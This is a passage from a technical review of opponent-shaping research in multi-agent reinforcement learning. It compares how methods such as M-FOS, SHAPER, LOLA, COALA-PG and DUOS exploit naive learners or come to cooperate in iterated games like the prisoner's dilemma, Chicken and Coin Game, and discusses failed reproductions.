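|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to 0.057) |

In matching pennies, exploitability fell in all ten runs. Against SHAPER, DUOS went from losing about 0.046 per round to winning 0.010, and against M-FOS it went from losing 0.010 to winning 0.062. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell in only three of five runs, and the interval for the change includes zero. DUOS's average tournament payoff in that game rose only slightly, from 2.162 to 2.182.

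DUOS had less to gain in the prisoner's dilemma, because even before this stage a dedicated exploiter could earn only 0.106 more than tit-for-tat did. The way Lee and colleagues chose the mix may also matter, because they rated each exploiter by how much it lowered DUOS's payoff. In matching pennies that loss equals the exploiter's gain, but in the prisoner's dilemma an opponent can lower DUOS's payoff by defecting, without exploiting it.

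After this training, DUOS earned 1.73 per round against M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma, and M-FOS earned 2.00. DUOS earned less than M-FOS with all five training seeds, but more than any naive-only shaper earned against another. M-FOS also earned more against DUOS than against any of those shapers. The exploiter stage hardly changed DUOS's overall result in this game, so most of this advantage probably comes from its earlier training, which included copies of itself and fixed strategies.

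Being hard to exploit can also lower an agent's payoff. In Chicken, DUOS played the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, did not give way to M-FOS, and earned 0.11. Lee and colleagues then trained a separate version on Chicken. This version did give way, earning 0.98 to M-FOS's 3.87. It was more exploitable than the original (0.885 against 0.020), but its average payoff in the tournament without SHAPER was higher (2.11 against 1.81). It still ranked third, where the original had ranked first, because its concessions also raised its rivals' scores.

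### More than two players

With three or more players, a shaper has to influence several learners at once and may share the game with other shapers. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended SHAPER to games with three to five players in *Leading the Pack*. Each meta-episode had 1,000 inner episodes of 100 rounds, and the learners used PPO. When a game had several shapers, the outer optimiser selected whole groups, and the members of a group only played with each other. These shapers had therefore trained together, unlike those in the 2026 tournament.

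In the multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises every other player's by 2. A single SHAPER exploited its two co-players in every three-player game, but its success varied as the number of players grew. With more players, both SHAPER and LOLA also lost the advantage in total payoff that they had over naive learning. One likely reason is that a shaper with one opponent can punish that opponent alone for defecting, whereas in this game defecting to punish one player also hurts everyone who cooperated.

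The best number of shapers depended on the game:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers were the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell.
- In Snowdrift, one player has to clear a road that everyone uses, and extra shapers raised the total. Only one player needs to do the work, and several shapers found it easier to leave it to a naive learner.
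- In Tragedy of the Commons, everyone gets a benefit of 5 if enough players pay a cost of 3. Two shapers succeeded in the three-player version, where only one player can afford to defect. One shaper cooperated and the other defected. Coordination failed with more players or more shapers.
- Stag Hunt gave the same result as Tragedy of the Commons, which may seem to conflict with the 2026 tournament, where shapers coordinated almost perfectly.

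Stag Hunt has different payoffs in the two-player tournament and the three-player game. In the two-player version, neither player can gain by staying home while the other hunts. In the three-player version, everyone shares the catch, but only the hunters have points deducted for hunting. If all three hunt, each gets 3. If only two hunt, they get 1 each and the third player gets 4. Each player wants to be the one who stays home while the others hunt, which is the same conflict that made M-FOS and SHAPER crash in Chicken.

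Adding players can make coordination easier. In Tragedy of the Commons, three cooperators are enough for the good outcome with either four or five players. Random moves produce at least three cooperators 31% of the time with four players and 50% of the time with five, so the larger group finds that outcome more easily at the start of learning.

A shaper can also handle several opponents without meta-learning. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, a method by Duque and colleagues that changes the quantity an ordinary policy-gradient learner follows. A player's advantage $A$ measures how much better than expected a joint move was for that player. Agent $i$ replaces its own advantage at time $t$ with

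$$A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t$$

where $\gamma$ discounts over time and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. If the agent has recently done better than expected, it favours moves that help the others. If it has done worse, it favours moves that hurt them. The inner sum is the same for every $j$, so the agent reacts to how the whole group has treated it, which again makes it hard to punish only the player responsible. Lee and colleagues tried to include Advantage Alignment in the 2026 tournament, but none of their six test runs reproduced its published prisoner's dilemma result, so the tournament has no match between it and a meta-learned shaper.

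## Training shapers against each other, starting from naive learners

M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners ended close to mutual defection when they played each other. Lu and colleagues had avoided this in 2022 by training two M-FOS agents together, a procedure they call meta-self-play. Those pairs cooperated in about 99% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) points out that the M-FOS paper contains two algorithms. Training against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, and meta-self-play leads to reciprocity. The results table lists both under the name M-FOS, but the agent that averaged −0.51 against a naive learner is a different network from the ones that averaged −1.01 against each other. Lu and colleagues don't report how the pairs that learned to cooperate would have treated a naive learner.

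### No infinite regress, but many possible endings

When two LOLA agents play each other, each differentiates through a naive update, although the other makes a LOLA update. To correct this, each would have to differentiate through the other's LOLA update, then through the corrected version of that update, and so on without end. M-FOS avoids the problem because its outer optimiser uses only payoffs, so the other shaper's reactions are part of the experience it learns from.

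However, PPO treats the other network as a fixed part of the environment when it updates the shaper's weights. Each shaper steers the other's policies within a meta-episode, but between meta-episodes it learns much as a naive learner does. Two shapers trained against each other are therefore independent learners in a general-sum game, and Lu and colleagues warn that the result of such learning is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point.

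Shapers trained against each other can reach an equilibrium of mutual defection. If one network always outputs a policy of constant defection, the other can do no better than defect too. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) makes a similar point about the ordinary repeated game. Players need memory to sustain cooperation, but even with memory there are still equilibria in which both always defect, and these can attract learners more strongly than the cooperative ones.

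Meulemans and colleagues found the same problem in groups of only learning-aware agents, which could not escape mutual defection. They attribute this to the agents no longer seeing anyone learn, so an agent's experience contains no evidence that rewarding cooperation would make the other player more cooperative later.

### The schedule

Lu and colleagues start training against naive learners and gradually replace them with the other shaper. A number $\lambda$ gives the probability that a shaper trains against naive learners at a given point. If $J(\theta_X,\text{naive})$ is X's expected total payoff against a naive learner and $J(\theta_X,\theta_Y)$ its expected total payoff against the other shaper, X trains on

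$$J_\lambda(\theta_X,\theta_Y) = \lambda\,J(\theta_X,\text{naive}) + (1-\lambda)\,J(\theta_X,\theta_Y)$$

and Y does the same with the roles reversed. At $\lambda = 1$ the other shaper's weights drop out, so each agent has an ordinary single-agent problem and learns to exploit naive learners. At $\lambda = 0$ the two train only against each other. Lu and colleagues aim to lower $\lambda$ slowly enough that both agents always play near-optimally for the current mix of opponents.

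The idea comes partly from the tracing procedure, which the game theorist John Harsanyi devised to choose among several equilibria. As *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) describes it, the procedure starts from an initial guess about how players will behave and follows the equilibria of a series of auxiliary games until it reaches an equilibrium of the real game. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) gives a version with a simple formula. It begins with a game $G_0$ that has one obvious solution, such as a game that pays each player 1 for its first move and 0 for any other, and follows the equilibria of

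$$(1-t)\,G_0 + t\,G$$

as $t$ goes from 0 to the real game $G$ at 1. In meta-self-play, the problem of exploiting naive learners takes the place of $G_0$, and $1-\lambda$ takes the place of $t$.

Lu and colleagues say that the exact tracing procedure is impractical with neural networks, and that their method only approximates it. The exact procedure stays on an equilibrium at every step, but PPO may fall behind as the equilibrium changes. If it does, the starting point no longer determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

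The paper describes the schedule only in words. Lee and colleagues took the numbers from the released code when they reran it in 2026.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in λ per update | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| Update at which λ reaches 0 | 667 of 1,024 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Last update against naive learners, in the reruns | 619 to 650 | 169 to 195 |
| Share of updates in which the shapers met | 66–68% | 89–91% |
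| Meta-episodes per update | 4,096 | 1, with 512 parallel games |
| Meta-episodes between the two shapers | about 2.8 million | about 900 |

The two shapers start from different random weights, and each trains on its own payoff. In each update, they either play each other or each play their own batch of naive learners.

### Why extortion is a useful place to start

Agents that have learned to exploit naive learners can go on to cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues showed this in the prisoner's dilemma, using memory-one policies and exact gradients. They trained agents against naive learners until the agents extorted them, then let two of these agents learn against each other, and the two came to cooperate. They write that the same happens when an agent trains against itself, though they don't show those runs. They offer this shift from extortion to cooperation as the reason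 Lu and colleagues' schedule succeeds.

A learner facing an extortioner still gains by cooperating more, so when two extortioners learn together, each gives the other a reason to cooperate. Two players who always defect give each other no such reason, because neither responds to what the other does.

The naive-only shapers in the 2026 tournament could not make this change because their weights were frozen. In meta-self-play, the outer optimiser updates both networks hundreds more times after they first play each other.

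### What the trained pairs achieved

These 2022 results are average payoffs per player when agents play others of the same type. The Coin Game figures are totals over a meta-episode.

| Game | Two M-FOS agents trained together | Two LOLA agents | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.01 | −1.09 | −1.98 |
| Chicken | −0.01 | −85.96 | 0.00 |
| Coin Game | 20.56 | not run | 4.25 |

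In the prisoner's dilemma, both players averaged −1.01, which is possible only if both cooperated in about 99% of rounds. Lu and colleagues plotted the policies that 32 pairs were using at the end of a meta-episode, and most were close to tit-for-tat. As far as they knew, no earlier algorithm had learned tit-for-tat against itself without second-order derivatives, access to the opponent's payoffs or hand-coding.

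The Chicken result is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks. The two players' payoffs sum to zero unless they crash, so a pair's average of −0.01 shows only that they crashed in about one round in 10,000. The average would be about the same whether both agents swerved or one always drove straight and the other always gave way. Telling these cases apart would require each player's payoff in each run.

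Based on their scores in Coin Game, two M-FOS agents together took about 41 more coins of their own colour than of each other's over a meta-episode, compared with 8 or 9 more for two PPO learners.

All of these results come from PPO, since Lu and colleagues report no meta-self-play for the genetic algorithm. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm found a way to exploit its opponent while PPO learned to cooperate, so the cooperative pairs haven't been tested against the optimiser most likely to find a weakness in them.

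### The 2026 rerun

In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues' M-FOS pairs averaged 2.988 per player per round, where full cooperation gives 3. A single defection in a round lowers the pair's total by 1, so both players must have cooperated in at least 97.6% of rounds. They cooperated almost fully from the first match, and fully without the random noise that M-FOS adds to its choice of policy.

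The rerun was less successful in Coin Game. Lee and colleagues decided in advance that it would pass if at least two of three seeds reached 15.4, three quarters of the 2022 score. The original code scored 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42, so only one seed reached the threshold and the rerun failed. All three seeds beat the 4.25 that two PPO learners scored in 2022, and their average of 15.2 is just below the threshold, but the worst seed scored less than half of the published figure.

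Lee and colleagues then trained three pairs on the tournament's version of the game, with totals of 29.95, 25.98 and −3.48. The first two pairs cooperated better than the 2022 agents, but the third failed, doing slightly worse than two players who take every coin regardless of colour. The average they report, 0.073 per step, does not show this difference.

The schedule may be too fast for this game. With $\lambda$ falling to 0 in 200 updates, each shaper gets only about 100 updates against naive learners, whereas Lee and colleagues trained an M-FOS agent against naive learners alone for 1,000 updates. The shapers have probably not learned to steer a naive learner, as the schedule intends, by the time they train only against each other. Repeating the runs with a slower fall in $\lambda$ would test this.

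### Three meanings of "copy"

Reports of how a shaper does "against itself" can describe three different matches.

- A **training partner** is the other agent from the same training run. The two have different weights, but each has adapted to the other over the whole run.
- A **duplicate** has exactly the same weights. Two people who deploy the same trained system would create this match.
- An **independently trained agent** comes from the same method but a separate run, with its own random seed. This is closest to two developers using the same published recipe.

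Two agents that learn to cooperate with each other in training may not cooperate with an agent they did not train with, since they may rely on habits that only the two of them share. A copy of an agent has the same habits, though it need not share the agent's interests or give way to it. Only a match between independently trained agents shows whether different training runs produce compatible behaviour.

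| Agent | Opponent | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, meta-self-play (Lu and colleagues) | Training partner | −1.01, where mutual cooperation gives −1 |
| M-FOS, meta-self-play (Lee and colleagues) | Training partner | 2.988, where mutual cooperation gives 3 |
| M-FOS, trained only on naive learners | Duplicate | Slightly worse than two naive learners |
| DUOS | Duplicate | Nearly full cooperation |
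| DUOS | Independently trained agent | Nearly full cooperation |

Both meta-self-play results therefore come from agents that trained together. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report a match between M-FOS agents from different meta-self-play runs. Agents from different runs might well cooperate, because two players that both use something close to tit-for-tat cooperate even if they trained separately. But each network chooses a new policy after every inner episode, and it could respond badly to a policy that its training partner never used.

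The distinction matters for claims about what would happen if many people used M-FOS. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a post on which Lu and others commented before publication, cites an estimate that extortion can spread to about 40% of a human population before extortioners meet each other too often. The post puts this limit at 0% for M-FOS because M-FOS cooperates with itself, and infers that a world full of M-FOS agents that keep learning would be as cooperative as possible. That inference applies a result for agents trained together to every pair of M-FOS agents. Duplicates with frozen weights that had trained only on naive learners cooperated poorly.

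The same post is more tentative about stability, and lists as an open question whether training two M-FOS agents against each other can lead to a bad equilibrium. The Coin Game seed that ended at −3.48 suggests that it can.

DUOS has the broadest results against copies of itself. When two DUOS agents played the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the meta-episode and in 99.8% of the final rounds. Much of the shortfall from full cooperation probably comes from early in the meta-episode, because each agent starts from a random policy. Lee and colleagues also paired agents from different training seeds, and cooperation rose in much the same way. With the same rule and no further training, DUOS agents averaged 2.92 in Chicken, where mutual swerving scores 3, and 3.79 out of 4 in Stag Hunt.

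In Coin Game, by contrast, two DUOS agents earned only 0.014 per step, about a fifth of the M-FOS training partners' average. This was still the highest score any tournament entrant earned against a copy of itself in that game.

### When copies share the credit

DUOS's cooperation with copies of itself has a simpler explanation than mutual shaping. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS on its own payoff against every other kind of opponent, but when it played a copy, they credited both players with the average of their two payoffs.

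To see what this changes, let $U(\eta,\eta')$ be the expected payoff of a player that uses rule $\eta$ against an opponent that uses rule $\eta'$. Two copies have the same rule, but a self-interested player changes only its own and treats the other's as fixed. It therefore follows

$$\partial_1 U(\eta,\eta)$$

the derivative with respect to the first rule alone. When the copies share the credit, their combined updates follow

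$$\partial_1 U(\eta,\eta) + \partial_2 U(\eta,\eta) = \frac{d}{d\eta}\,U(\eta,\eta)$$

The additional term is the effect of a player's rule on the other player's payoff, which a self-interested player in the prisoner's dilemma ignores.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with Lu and colleagues' payoffs, a player that cooperates with probability $p$ against one that cooperates with probability $q$ gets $U(p,q) = -2 + 2q - p$. A self-interested player's gradient in $p$ is −1, so it learns to defect. Under shared credit the gradient is −1 + 2 = +1, so both copies learn to cooperate. Neither can be shaping the other, because there is no later round in which to reward or punish. They cooperate because the objective rewards them for the pair's total payoff.

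Lerer and Peysakhovich say that training on summed payoffs is equivalent to having one "super-agent" control both players. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they too use "a common-interest objective". In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, the average payoff of two copies of the rule is always 0, so the rule learns nothing from playing copies of itself.

Shared credit can also arise without averaging. A search method such as a genetic algorithm maximises the same shared objective, $U(\eta,\eta)$, if it scores each candidate network by its payoff against a copy of itself. The interpretation of a self-play result therefore depends on what each player was rewarded for and whether the optimiser changed both players at once.

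An exploratory version of DUOS shows that the shared objective makes the problem much easier. After seeing the self-play scores, Lee and colleagues trained DUOS only against copies of itself, with shared credit from the first step and no naive learners. It reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by the ninth or tenth match and averaged about 2.97, close to the M-FOS pairs, after about a tenth as many meta-episodes between copies. It also learned to cooperate in Chicken and Stag Hunt. Under similar conditions, Meulemans and colleagues' groups of purely self-interested learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Shared credit would produce this difference, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

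M-FOS also behaves differently when its objective changes. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation post, M-FOS agents rewarded for both players' average payoff led every opponent they were tested against to mutual cooperation.

The M-FOS meta-self-play results are better evidence that self-interested shapers can learn to cooperate, because each agent trained on its own payoff, whereas DUOS's training directly rewarded it for treating copies well. DUOS's results do show that a rule can cooperate with copies, including independently trained ones, and still exploit naive learners. DUOS is never told which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to adjust to the opponent's moves.

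Although DUOS was trained with shared credit, it does not cooperate unconditionally, since even an exploiter trained against it earned little more than tit-for-tat did. It is unclear whether DUOS would have learned this behaviour from self-interest alone. Testing that would require a version that credits each copy with only its own payoff, trained once from scratch and once after starting against naive learners, and Lee and colleagues report no such run.

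## Training in mixed pools

Lu and colleagues' M-FOS pairs learned to cooperate when trained on a schedule that removed naive learners before training ended. Meulemans and colleagues kept naive learners in the pool throughout. Their shapers, which they call learning-aware agents, trained partly against naive learners and partly against each other, and learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate among themselves.

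Extorting naive learners earns more reward than always defecting, so training against them moves agents away from defection. When two agents that have learned to extort then meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate.

### The two gradients

Meulemans and colleagues worked this out in a prisoner's dilemma with exact payoffs, in which mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Every agent has a memory-one policy, and a learning-aware agent keeps the same five probabilities for the whole meta-episode. Between meta-episodes, the learning-aware agent X follows

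$$\lambda\,\nabla_x \bar V_X(x;\text{naive}) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_x V_X(x,y)$$

Here $\bar V_X$ is X's total payoff over a meta-episode against a naive learner, including the effect of $x$ on the learner's updates, and $V_X(x,y)$ is X's payoff against another learning-aware agent with policy $y$. The share of play against naive learners, $\lambda$, stays constant, whereas it changes in M-FOS's schedule.

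The second term is the gradient a naive learner would follow. When two learning-aware agents with memory-one policies play each other, neither changes during a meta-episode, so neither has an opponent whose learning it can shape.

A simplified case shows how the first term draws an agent away from defection. Suppose that a naive learner cooperates with probability $z$ whatever happened in the last round. X always defects, except that it cooperates with probability $p$ after the learner has cooperated. X then averages $(2-p)z$ and the learner averages $(2p-1)z$. The learner's gradient is $2p-1$, so after $m$ updates of size $\eta$ its cooperation rate is

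$$z_m = z_0 - \eta m\,(1-2p)$$

If X starts at constant defection ($p=0$) and raises $p$ slightly, its payoff in episode $m$ changes at the rate

$$4\eta m - z_m$$

The first part is X's gain from rewarding the learner, which has kept $2\eta m$ more of its cooperation, with each unit adding 2 to X's payoff. The second part, $z_m$, is the payoff X gives up to provide the reward. This loss exceeds the gain only in the early episodes. Over the whole meta-episode, X benefits from rewarding the learner if a learner facing constant defection would lose more than about two-fifths of its initial cooperation by the end. If the other player does not learn during the meta-episode, X takes the loss and gains nothing.

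Meulemans and colleagues checked the full game numerically and found the same pull. At mutual defection, if the pool contains any naive learners, the gradient is zero for four of the five probabilities once they hit their lower limit. It is nonzero for the fifth, the chance of cooperating after the agent has defected and the other player has cooperated, which is the $p$ of the simplified case. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium of the mixed pool.

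In another experiment, agents started close to constant defection, with about a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation. Over eight seeds, they quickly learned to shape naive learners. Their chance of cooperating in the first round rose later, because shaping naive learners gives no reason to open with cooperation. The incentive to do so comes from the other learning-aware agents, once they have started to reward cooperation, and it led to a rapid shift to cooperation.

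### When mutual extortion leads to cooperation

Two extorting agents give each other a reason to cooperate only if both reciprocate enough. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives the exact condition for players who respond only to the other player's last move. A player's reciprocity $r$ is its chance of cooperating after the other cooperates, minus its chance of cooperating after the other defects. In the payoffs used here, one more cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 and returns $2r$ from a partner with reciprocity $r$. The player's gradient therefore points towards cooperation if $r$ is above one half. In general, the threshold is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff the other player gains.

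An extortioner with a factor of 3 has a reciprocity of 5/7, or about 0.71. If two such players both follow Wolfe and Plotkin's gradients in small steps, they first become more forgiving after a defection, which lowers their reciprocity to about 0.6. By then they cooperate often enough for each to gain by answering cooperation more reliably, and their reciprocity recovers. They reach full cooperation and settle on a generous form of tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives half of all defections.

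Two players that extort more harshly may not reach cooperation. An extortioner with a factor of 7 cooperates with probability 0.6 after cooperation. If two of these players follow the same gradients, their reciprocity has fallen to one half by the time each cooperates in just under a quarter of rounds. The gradient is zero at that point, so they stay there. Meulemans and colleagues' agents have all five memory-one probabilities and discount later rounds, so the limit would be different in their game. The calculation still shows that the outcome of mutual extortion depends on how harsh it is.

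In the paper's runs, over 32 seeds, training in the mixed pool led learning-aware agents to cooperate with each other. Agents trained in a pool without naive learners stayed in mutual defection, as the second gradient would suggest. When $\lambda$ is zero, the learning-aware agents in this game are ordinary gradient learners.

Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium of the mixed pool. Agents that started with it moved away because a slightly different policy gets a naive learner to cooperate sooner. With their new policies, the agents still cooperated fully with each other. A shaper trained in a mixed pool may therefore cooperate without playing textbook tit-for-tat.

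### Why two LOLA agents cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues use the same two pressures to explain LOLA, which has no naive learners in its training. They let the agent look ahead through $K$ naive learning steps instead of one, so it tries to increase:

$$V_X\big(x,\; y+\Delta_1 y+\dots+\Delta_K y\big)$$

The simulated learner starts from the real opponent's current policy $y$ and responds to shaping as a naive learner would, which rewards extortion. After only a step or two of look-ahead, it is still close to $y$, so if the real opponent is another extorting LOLA agent, the simulation also includes the losses from facing one.

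With a long look-ahead, the simulated learner has moved far from the real opponent by the time the agent evaluates its payoff. The agent then learns to extort a learner that gives in, although its real opponent does not. Across 64 seeds, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated few steps and earned less as the number rose to 20. One of their 20-step policies extorted a new naive learner, so they had not simply learned to defect.

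If this explanation is right, restoring the missing pressure should restore cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by mixing in the agent's plain gradient against the real opponent. They gave it no weight for one or two simulated steps, 25% for three, 40% for ten and 60% for twenty. This raised the scores of agents that simulated many steps. Because they chose a separate weight for each number of steps, the test shows that the missing gradient helps, but not that any fixed amount is enough.

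Lu and colleagues list LOLA's short look-ahead among its weaknesses, and it probably is one against a naive learner. On this account, the short look-ahead is also why two LOLA agents cooperate. Long-horizon LOLA agents failed in the same way as M-FOS and SHAPER agents trained only against naive learners: each side held out for a concession that neither had learned to make.

### Agents with a memory of the whole meta-episode

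The exact game assumes that agents know each other's policies. Meulemans and colleagues then tested the explanation with COALA-PG, their policy-gradient method for shapers that observe only the moves played. Each shaper was a recurrent network whose memory covered a full meta-episode of 20 inner episodes, each 10 rounds long. Naive learners had the same kind of network, but its memory covered only the current episode. They updated after every episode, using a batch of 16 parallel games.

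The pool held four learning-aware agents and ten starting policies for naive learners. In each match, a learning-aware agent met a naive learner with probability 0.75 and otherwise one of the other three learning-aware agents, never itself. Meulemans and colleagues chose the training settings using three seeds and then ran five new seeds.

| Training pool | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners only | COALA-PG | Extorted the naive learners |
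| 75% naive learners | COALA-PG | Cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners |
| No naive learners | COALA-PG | Did not cooperate |
| 75% naive learners | M-FOS's update rule | Mutual defection |
| 75% naive learners | LOLA's update, with derivatives | Cooperated with each other |

Agents trained with M-FOS's rule did not learn to cooperate, even though most of their opponents were naive learners. They defected against naive learners from the start of a meta-episode and never learned to shape them, which is the step that is supposed to lead away from defection. Meulemans and colleagues trace this to how the rule weights payoffs when the opponent learns from a batch of games. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agents did cooperate, but unlike these agents, they saw exact policies and payoffs. A pool with naive learners therefore leads to cooperation only if the training method can learn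 from them.

In a further experiment, COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained against each other and against naive learners. Mutual cooperation pays 1 per round, and the COALA-PG agents averaged 0.850 and the M-FOS agents 0.853, which means that both sides cooperated in about 85% of rounds. M-FOS agents ended in mutual defection when their learning-aware opponents were other M-FOS agents.

Meulemans and colleagues describe this as shaping M-FOS into cooperation. That fits their explanation, because an agent that follows its plain gradient will cooperate with an opponent that reciprocates enough. But the COALA-PG agents did not extort the M-FOS agents they are supposed to have shaped, since they did not earn more than them. The M-FOS agents must also have learned to respond to defection, or the COALA-PG agents would have gained by defecting more.

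They did not pair COALA-PG with LOLA. A LOLA agent would complete its learning within one COALA-PG meta-episode, and the COALA-PG agent would practise against thousands of such learning processes. They expect COALA-PG would extort LOLA as it extorts naive learners. Lu and colleagues' results for M-FOS against LOLA suggest that the outcome could depend on the optimiser.

### A game that takes several moves to cooperate

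Meulemans and colleagues also used CleanUp-lite, a two-player game on a 5-by-4 grid in which cooperating takes sustained work, rather than a single move as in the prisoner's dilemma. One column of the grid is a river and another is an orchard. A player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, but apples grow only while the river is fairly clean. No apples grow when three river cells are dirty, as they are at the start of the game. At each step, a new patch of dirt appears with probability 0.35. Players clean by walking over the dirt, which earns no reward, so each would prefer that the other did it. A player can also zap a nearby opponent, with a 90% chance of freezing it for five steps.

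When COALA-PG agents trained only on naive learners, the naive learners cleaned much more than the agents and zapped them less often, so the orchard had more apples. Over five seeds, the COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the other methods, and the naive learners that faced them earned more than those that faced the other agents. An exploited player in this game can therefore be better off than it would be against a less skilful opponent.

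The mixed pool had three learning-aware agents and three naive learners, and 75% of matches were again against naive learners. The COALA-PG agents earned more against each other than agents trained with the other methods did. They also divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less. They zapped each other less than COALA-PG agents zapped naive learners in the first experiment.

Meulemans and colleagues started each naive learner in this pool as a copy of one of the current learning-aware agents, because a beginner would learn the game too slowly to matter within a meta-episode. Meta-episodes lasted only five inner episodes, so a naive learner could update four times before the last episode. This is close to what a LOLA agent simulates, and by the explanation above, such learners could supply both pressures on their own. Removing either the naive learners or the matches between learning-aware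 agents would show which part of the pool mattered, but Meulemans and colleagues report the pool without naive learners only for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Fixed strategies in place of naive learners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes the naive learners and the meta-episodes. Its agents play single games of 100 rounds with the same payoffs. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against memory-one strategies with five random, fixed cooperation probabilities. Agents get no label identifying the opponent.

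An agent that meets many unknown strategies has to infer from the first rounds what it is facing and then adjust. Weis and colleagues call this in-context learning, because the network's memory changes while its weights stay the same. They propose that this adjustment plays the same role as a naive learner's updates. An agent that adapts during a game can be steered, so another agent can learn to extort it through slower updates to the extorting agent's weights. Each agent therefore adapts quickly within a game and also learns, more slowly, to shape the others.

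The agents were trained with two methods: advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and predictive policy improvement, which the study introduced. The second method trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards of a game, uses that network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and makes moves with higher simulated payoffs more likely. The network then trains again on the games played, for 30 phases in all.

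Agents trained with either method reached cooperation over 10 seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the set-up in two ways, and both changes ended in mutual defection:

- **No fixed strategies.** The agents played only against another learning agent.
- **Labelled opponents.** The agents still met both kinds of opponent, but at the start of each game they received the exact policy of a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros if the opponent was a learning agent.

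Labelled agents meet the same opponents as unlabelled ones, so the second result shows that varied opponents are not enough to produce cooperation. A label lets an agent play one way against fixed strategies and another against learning agents. Its games against learning agents then become a separate problem, the same as training without fixed strategies, which leads to defection. Without labels, the agent has to open every game in the same way, so what it learns from fixed strategies carries over to its games with learning agents.

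For predictive policy improvement, the first change removed more than the fixed strategies. Weis and colleagues normally pretrain its network on 200,000 games between random memory-one strategies. In the version without fixed strategies, they replaced those games with random sequences of moves, so the network also lost any earlier experience of players that respond. A2C has no such pretraining and also collapsed, so the A2C runs are stronger evidence for the conclusion.

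### Testing the steps one at a time

Weis and colleagues also tested each step of the explanation separately.

1. **Best response.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies and then matched it with particular ones. It moved towards the best reply to each within a single game.
2. **Extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the reward. With A2C the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, and with predictive policy improvement about 0.9.
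3. **Mutual extortion.** They took two of the extorting agents and trained them against each other. Each one steered the other towards cooperation during a game, and the changes to their weights then reinforced this from one game to the next.

The 0.9 in the second step is below the payoff for mutual cooperation. That agent scored higher than its opponent but did not get it to cooperate fully. The two scores were also earned against different victims, since each method trained its own frozen agent. Weis and colleagues note that the A2C agent may have found a better way to exploit its victim or had an easier victim. Its results during a game were irregular, which they interpret as a complex strategy aimed at that one opponent.

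The evidence is weakest for the third step. Agents trained with predictive policy improvement began to cooperate and kept cooperating. Agents trained with A2C also began to cooperate, but on some of the five seeds they later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Another possible reason is that the third step has no fixed strategies. Once two agents nearly always cooperate, they rarely have to respond to a defection, so training does little to preserve that response. If it fades, defection becomes the better choice again. In the full pool, where A2C agents did converge to cooperation, the fixed strategies keep defecting, so the agents keep practising their response. Rerunning the failed seeds with the fixed strategies added back into the third step would test this explanation.

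### The failed reproduction

The only independent attempt to reproduce the mixed pool failed. Lee and colleagues' rebuilt version of COALA-PG had passed the check for training on naive learners alone, but in the mixed-pool check its recovery score was 0.035, well below the 0.5 needed to pass. They repeated the mixed-pool run with the original number of optimiser steps per iteration, in case their own choice was the cause, and it failed again.

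The rebuilt agents learned to exploit naive learners, so the first of the two steps worked. They did not then move from extortion to cooperation, which is the step that Meulemans and colleagues' explanation adds. The cause could be a detail missing from the published description, which is hard to check because no code was released. The original result could also hold only for a narrow range of settings, since Meulemans and colleagues chose theirs from a search over several options.

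The strength of the extortion may also matter. The rebuilt agents earned about 1.4 against naive learners, close to the limit of 1.5 for a fixed extortionate strategy in this game. At that level the victim gains little from cooperating, and the earlier calculation with two extortioners suggests that such players may give each other too little reason to cooperate. The A2C agents that later fell back to defection had also extorted more than the agents that stayed cooperative (1.25 compared with 0.9). These results come from three different set-ups, and the rebuilt agents may have earned much of their return by defecting late in the meta-episode. A designer could test the idea by limiting how much the agents exploit naive learners and measuring how well they cooperate with each other.

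Weis and colleagues' results do not independently confirm those in the COALA-PG paper, because three of the seven researchers, including Meulemans, also worked on that paper, and the A2C training follows its protocol. But the same group did get cooperation from two quite different kinds of pool.

### Other ways to reach cooperation

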